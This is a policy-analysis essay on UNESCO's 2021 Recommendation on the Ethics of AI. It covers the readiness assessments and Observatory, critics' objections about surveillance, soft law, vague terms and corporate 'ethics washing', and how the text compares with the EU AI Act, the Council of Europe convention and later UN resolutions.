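Shortly before the 2024 forum, ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* reported support that was planned, not yet given. ILIA's article, from later in 2024, reported that about 50 countries were working with the RAM, 14 of them in Latin America. It named only Chile as having finished and said reports from Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were due in the following months. That December, Rosanna Fanni, who works on AI ethics at UNESCO, spoke of assessments in over 60 countries, according to Digital Watch's *WS #45 Fostering EthicsByDesign w DataGovernance & Multistakeholder* (2024).

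By November 2025, over 70 countries were "currently" implementing the RAM, according to a submission by UNESCO (2025) to a UN commission on science and technology. That wording covers everything from a launch event to a finished report. Ramos's present biography gives the number as more than 80. A place on such a list may mean little. Kazakhstan was only starting in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*, yet a count of countries "implementing" the RAM would treat it the same as Chile.

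UNESCO's submission also lists the funders. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has funded assessments in 15 countries over three rounds and Japan has funded them in 24, while the European Commission is supporting a project in 18. That is 57 countries if none is counted twice. The six assessments in the foundation's latest round were still under way. These figures count countries in the programme, so they can't be used to work out how many reports exist either.

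The number of published reports is much harder to find than the number of participants. Besides Chile and Mexico, there are reports for at least five more countries:

- Bangladesh, whose report UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) makes available
- Cambodia, with *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026)
- Laos, where UNESCO (2026) announced a launch for January
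- India, which launched its report at its own AI summit, as described in CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)
- El Salvador, the subject of Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*

UNESCO's 2025 submission also quotes assessment findings from Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya. That makes 11 countries with at least some results. The real total is probably higher, but 11 is well below 70 or 80, and the submission gives no total for completed assessments.

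The findings UNESCO chose to quote are mostly about development. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns. Only 15% of South Africans had basic computer skills. Indonesia spent 0.2% of GDP on research. Ramos's usual examples, however, are biased algorithms and spying on dissidents. The selection may exaggerate the contrast, because the UN commission had asked about science and innovation.

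### The Global Forum and the Observatory

UNESCO launched both tools on 13 December 2022 at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, held in Prague during the Czech presidency of the European Union. In her foreword to the RAM manual, Ramos wrote that work had begun with several countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Europe. Her article with Mazzucato, which asked who was in charge of AI, came out less than two weeks after the forum.

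The second forum opened in Kranj, Slovenia, on 5 February 2024, and UNESCO used it to launch the Observatory website. In her interview with Arévalo that day, Ramos called the site a kind of mirror that would show what states were really doing, "beyond grand declarations". She said it would hold all the countries' diagnoses and work plans, and people would see who was paying attention to these technologies and who wasn't. Eight technology companies, including Microsoft, also agreed at Kranj to apply the Recommendation in their own work.

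Bangkok hosted the third forum in June 2025. In its submission to the UN commission, UNESCO presents a "global peer review" of assessments there as a form of accountability. Governments may take their results more seriously if they have to discuss them in front of others, though a conference discussion puts only mild pressure on them. UNESCO chose Riyadh for the 2026 forum, and its choice of hosts has also drawn criticism.

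Besides the assessments, the Observatory has country profiles, a "lab" where experts publish research and policy advice, and global statistics on AI incidents, national strategies, private investment and patents, according to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. Some of this is useful background, but a count of patents doesn't measure whether a government treats people fairly.

A more basic weakness of the website is that a government can stay off it by not taking part. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* describes the site as the home for results from all participating countries, but when a report is missing, visitors can't tell whether the country refused, lacked the money or is still working on it. The reports also go out of date. Mexico's, for example, describes the strengths of two institutions that no longer exist.

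### How much the RAM can measure

The most obvious reason to doubt the assessments is that governments help to assess themselves. Chile's ministries answered their own questionnaire. UNESCO worked with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI development programme, in India and with the national AI agency in El Salvador. The Salvadoran assessment described the country's legal framework as strong.

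But some self-assessments are unflattering. According to Cambodia's report, the country has no finalised AI strategy and its institutions are fragmented, and Mexico's report is harsh about the federal government. The wider consultation probably encourages candour, because officials will find it harder to claim that everything is fine when academics and campaigners also take part. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* reports that more than 600 people were consulted in India, but that figure does not show how much they influenced the final text.

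UNESCO decided against ranking countries because, according to the manual, the exercise should encourage governments to share good practices and collect better data. A sensible argument for this decision is that the RAM is voluntary, and a government that expected to rank near the bottom might refuse to take part, even though it could be the one most in need of help.

Outsiders can't easily compare one country with another, although Ramos promised "comparative information" in her foreword. Teams may leave some questions unanswered or use local data that don't match other countries' figures, and UNESCO adjusts each assessment to the budget available. On cybersecurity, the Mexican team consulted the International Telecommunication Union's index instead of the consumer website in the manual. The index was a better choice, but it makes Mexico harder to compare with countries that used the website.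 Mexico's report also includes many rankings by other organisations, so the country was still ranked.

Governments face no penalty for a bad result or for ignoring the roadmap. UNESCO hopes that the evidence will prompt them to invest where they are weak, and Chile's experience best supports that hope. Mexico's shows that a government can receive a detailed report and then remove some of the institutions it relied on.

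A separate project, the Global Index on Responsible AI, scores countries whether or not they volunteer. The average score in its latest edition was about 35 out of 100, according to the EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Where governments had active frameworks for AI, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. Some governments may have acted without leaving evidence the researchers could find. Even so, a tool that mainly records which laws and strategies exist could easily credit a government for rules that nobody applies.

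## What critics say about UNESCO's approach, and the replies

Few critics of the Recommendation argue with Ramos herself. Kyle Wiggers of VentureBeat, a technology news site, came closest in November 2021, when he doubted that the text would change China's behaviour and then quoted her on its purpose. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* noted that she had condemned mass surveillance without naming any country or company that practises it. Globethics' *Presenting Inclusive AI for a Better Future at UNESCO Global Forum* (2024) combines a complaint about AI governance in general with congratulations to Ramos. Lawyers, academics and campaign groups have mostly directed their objections at the text or at UNESCO, but these objections still matter to her case because she was defending the same text.

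### Surveillance after 2021

UNESCO cannot make a government stop using AI for mass surveillance. Wiggers saw China as the obvious test. He cited its hundreds of millions of cameras, facial recognition that Chinese companies had designed to pick out members of the persecuted Uighur minority, and contracts showing that the city of Zhoukou spent as much on surveillance as on education. He thought China was "unlikely to reverse course", whatever UNESCO adopted.

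These facts predate the adoption, so they explain the scepticism but can't show that the Recommendation failed. Iran is a better case. It helped negotiate the text and was a Member State when UNESCO adopted it. In March 2025 a fact-finding mission of independent experts working for the UN Human Rights Council presented the results of a two-year investigation into Iran's repression of the 2022 protests. In the UNOG Newsroom's *HRC Press Conference* (2025), one of the experts, Shaheen Sardar Ali, described the Nazer app, which people vetted by the government can use to report women who are not wearing a hijab. According to Al-Monitor (2025), the authorities extended the app in September 2024 to cover women in ambulances, taxis and public transport. The mission also found facial recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran, which the authorities used to find women with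 uncovered hair, as Dawn reported.

The mission applied human rights law, not the Recommendation. Under the Recommendation, a lawyer for the government could make a case. Nazer depends on people sending in reports, so it may not count as an AI system. The university gate does use AI, but the Recommendation never defines mass surveillance, and Iran could say the software enforces a dress code at one building. This is more or less what critics of soft law would predict.

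A treaty might not have helped these women either. Iran has been a party to the binding International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights since the 1970s, and the mission still found gross violations. A government that breaks binding law is unlikely to follow a voluntary text. Iran is therefore a poor guide to how governments behave when they take their legal obligations more seriously.

When journalists raised the problem in 2021, UNESCO's officials replied modestly that Member States realised the world needed the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to IPS. Ramos instead told Politico, in a remark quoted by Wiggers, that the Recommendation was "the code to change the [AI sector's] business model, more than anything". Her answer moves the argument from governments to companies. That may be a sensible view of where the text could do some good, but it doesn't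 help a student at the university gate.

### Soft law in Chile's AI bill

A better defence of soft law is that governments borrow from it. Global Partners Digital (2021) argued before the final negotiations that, with no global AI treaty in prospect, many states would look to texts like UNESCO's for guidance. The primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) adds that soft law is flexible and quick to put in place, although it can't protect rights by itself. Ganbaatar (2025), in *Do Ethics in AI Still Matter?*, links the Recommendation's continuing relevance to UNESCO's long history of setting standards.

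Chile's AI bill followed its country assessment. Radio Nuevo Mundo (2024) reported that the bill drew on European rules and on principles agreed at UNESCO and the OECD. According to a separate Radio Nuevo Mundo report (2024), the updated national AI policy covered governance and ethics in more depth than the 2021 version.

UNESCO had some influence on the bill, but a good deal of it comes from elsewhere. *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), the president's message introducing the bill, describes AI as machine-based systems that infer outputs, such as predictions or decisions, from the information they receive. This is close to the OECD's definition and far from UNESCO's "resembles intelligent behaviour". The difference matters because a court would have to decide whether a particular program falls under the law. The bill sorts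 systems by risk, which is the European approach. It would also give small firms priority access to spaces for testing AI. UNESCO had recommended supervised testing for Chile, but the EU's law provides for it too.

*Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), from Centro de Políticas Públicas UC, records that Chilean legislators had introduced their own bill in April 2023. Congress later merged the two bills, and the result was before a Senate committee according to an undated account by the legal website Derecho Artificial. UNESCO helped shape a bill that Chile would probably have written in some form anyway, so its effect was real but smaller than a count of countries "implementing" the Recommendation would suggest.

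### Common words, different meanings

Nearly two hundred governments could agree on the Recommendation partly because it left some of its terms open to interpretation. Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) points out that the text does not define "ethical values" or "just" societies, so a government can interpret them in ways that conflict with its human rights obligations. Iran's authorities, for example, could say that their dress patrols serve a just society. "Quality of life" is also undefined, but there the text at least adds that the result should not violate anyone's rights.

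The group had a related worry that an *ethical* impact assessment (EIA) might distract from assessments based purely on human rights, which have treaties and decades of case law behind them, whereas "ethics" can mean almost anything. It also wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for someone's rights, which is much broader than the Recommendation's rule on life and death decisions. Angshuman Kaushik, who summarised the text for *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), thought this rule probably referred to military uses of AI, but that this needed explaining.

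The negotiators dealt with some disagreements, such as the one over sexual orientation, by leaving the subject out. But they kept human rights above local customs, so under the Recommendation a government cannot justify a violation as part of its culture.

Some people object that the principles come from too few places. Analytics Drift, a technology website, reported concern among AI experts that few African voices had shaped global rules on AI ethics, even though Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning organisation, had held events in 27 African countries. The article doesn't name the experts, which makes the complaint hard to assess. The complaint applies less well to UNESCO than to most organisations, because Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the drafting group, is a South African philosopher, and the consultation included regional meetings. But attendance is weak evidence of influence, and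 a chair has to reflect the whole group's views.

UNESCO's best reply is its wide membership. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), 38 OECD members and eight other countries have signed the OECD's AI principles, far fewer than the 193 that adopted UNESCO's Recommendation. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) expects the Recommendation to influence many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America for this reason. It cites the Santiago Declaration, in which Latin American and Caribbean governments explicitly aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles. The Recommendation also says that English should not dominate AI at the expense of minority languages, which a group of rich English-speaking countries might easily have missed.

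Rostam Neuwirth, a law professor in Macau, went further in an opinion article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, welcoming the Recommendation as a sign of "an emerging global consensus on the ethical concerns". That seems right about the concerns, but it is much easier to agree that surveillance is worrying than to agree on which surveillance to stop.

### Companies as partners

Eight technology companies made promises at Kranj. UNESCO also has a Business Council for Ethics of AI, which brings together companies operating in Latin America. Microsoft and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica have co-chaired it. The danger is that companies get credit for being ethical without changing anything, which critics call "ethics washing".

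*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) takes up this idea, citing the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, and finds that UNESCO's text stops short of "holding industry meaningfully accountable". It also finds no real link between AI ethics education and the places where engineers design the systems. The paper is criticising the Recommendation, not Ramos or the business council, neither of which it discusses. But a voluntary promise to follow the Recommendation will do little to hold companies accountable if the text itself is weak on this point.

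In UNESCO's defence, these companies build the systems, and principles that reach only ministries won't affect many products. A public promise gives employees and customers something to quote when a company breaks it. Ramos's remark about changing the business model also makes more sense if UNESCO is talking to the businesses.

But her other views make the defence harder. If commercial competition usually outweighs principles, as she said, companies will break unaudited promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Microsoft also sells software to governments, so a visible role at UNESCO could help it look like a supplier that already meets the ethical conditions she wanted in public contracts. Independent checks on the companies' promises would answer most of this objection if the results were published and companies that failed were removed.

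### Investment and catastrophic risk

Fadi Daou of Globethics, a Geneva-based ethics organisation, told the forum in Kranj that governance focused too much on regulation and managing risk. He thought it should mainly set a strategy and find money for "inclusive and responsible innovation". He asked others to help secure investment funds for projects that use AI to narrow gaps within and between societies. He also said education was underrepresented in the discussion.

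The evidence from the country assessments supports Daou to some extent. Where most rural people have no internet connection, as in Kenya, rules on algorithms are unlikely to be the most urgent need. But Ramos wanted public spending on skills as well as new rules. UNESCO has little money of its own for connections, computers or teachers. The Global Fund for AI that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced in July 2026 is closer to what Daou wanted.

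Other people worry that a rights agenda pays too little attention to catastrophe. This worry follows from the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, although the letter's organisers were not attacking UNESCO. The Recommendation includes safety and security among its principles, but it sets no limits on training powerful models. Ramos's proposals for outside testing and licensing could reduce both kinds of harm if the tests covered both, because checking whether a benefits system treats women fairly does not show whether an AI agent can break out of the computer it runs on.

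A focus on human rights doesn't require this gap, since people who die in a catastrophe lose their rights too. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, seems to agree. In September 2026 he called for independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Ramos and UNESCO chose to concentrate on inequality and discrimination, and they could have covered more.

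### Treaties, European law and newer UN texts

The soft-law objection assumes that governments could have had something stronger. By late 2026 there were several texts to compare.

| Text | Who has accepted it | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 states | None, apart from a duty to report |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Signatories, but no ratifications by March 2026 | None until it enters into force |
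| EU AI Act, 2024 | Law in 27 countries | Fines and restrictions on sales |
| Human Rights Council Resolution 63/15, 2026 | Council members, without a vote | None |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention for signature in September 2024. Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine signed, as did several non-members, including Canada, Japan and Uruguay. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* reports that none of the signatories had ratified it by March 2026, so it did not yet bind any country. Even once it is in force, governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and many would describe surveillance that way.

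UNESCO's critics can't point to a global treaty that the Recommendation displaced. A treaty open to every country would probably have taken longer to negotiate and contained less, since delegates in the UNESCO talks accepted some of the stronger wording because it did not bind them.

The EU's law has more force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). This is much closer to the public authority that Ramos wanted than anything UNESCO can offer. The law works because companies want to sell in Europe. A small country has less leverage over them, and the Commission has none over the Iranian police.

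In 2021, a report on privacy from the office of Michelle Bachelet, Türk's predecessor, went further than UNESCO's text. It called for express bans on AI that cannot comply with human rights law, and for moratoriums on selling and using high-risk systems. But Bachelet's office did not have to win over governments, whereas UNESCO's text had the agreement of the governments whose behaviour it describes.

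The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, took up the subject on 6 October 2026. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, law professor Yuval Shany called Resolution 63/15 the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. Thirteen states sponsored the resolution, which asks governments to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to take appropriate measures against harm. It also supports impact assessments. La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) adds that a human should check any decision in which AI plays a part, and that Türk's office has to report back in a year. Shany welcomed the resolution but thought it fell short in several ways.

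Its preamble cites UNESCO's Recommendation, which supports the claim that soft law spreads, though so far it has spread here into more soft law. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, take a more favourable view in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026). They count the Recommendation among the texts that laid the foundation for AI governance based on human rights, and list what came later, including a UN scientific panel on AI and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. UNESCO was early, but it is hard to say how many of these developments would have happened without it, and ChatGPT probably did more to get governments interested.

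On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Recommendation's most obvious gap is its lack of independent oversight. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will have to get governments to agree to it.

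UNESCO now describes its role more modestly than Ramos did. Its Director-General, Khaled el-Enany, told the news agency AFP that it could become "a true moderator in this global debate" (Arab News, *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate*, 2026). In 2023, Ramos had claimed that UNESCO's framework offered guarantees, which is much more than getting people to talk to one another.

### The United States returns and leaves again

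Ramos cited the return of the United States to UNESCO in 2023 as a sign of influence. Hayley Wong of the South China Morning Post reported that 132 members voted to readmit it and 10, including China, voted against. American officials cared about who sets the standards for AI. In July 2021, four months before the Recommendation was adopted, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said, "We can't let China write the rules around AI." A government that rejoins for that reason may think UNESCO matters without being persuaded by its ethics.

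Global Issues' *UN laments US withdrawal from educational and cultural agency* (2025) reported on 22 July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO again. In its statement, the U.S. State Department (2025) objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", UNESCO's attention to the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine. Cottiero and Haggard (2025), in *Here We Go Again*, point out that Democratic and Republican administrations had both objected to admitting Palestine. None of the stated reasons concerned AI, so the departure, like the earlier return, was not a verdict on the Recommendation.

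The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, and the United States remains a full member until then. On 30 September, the Chinese news report *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (凤凰网, 2026) still listed UNESCO among the organisations the United States had announced it would leave. The withdrawal changes little in law, because the Recommendation never bound the United States. But the home government of many of the companies whose business model Ramos hoped to change will no longer take part in UNESCO's discussions of that model.
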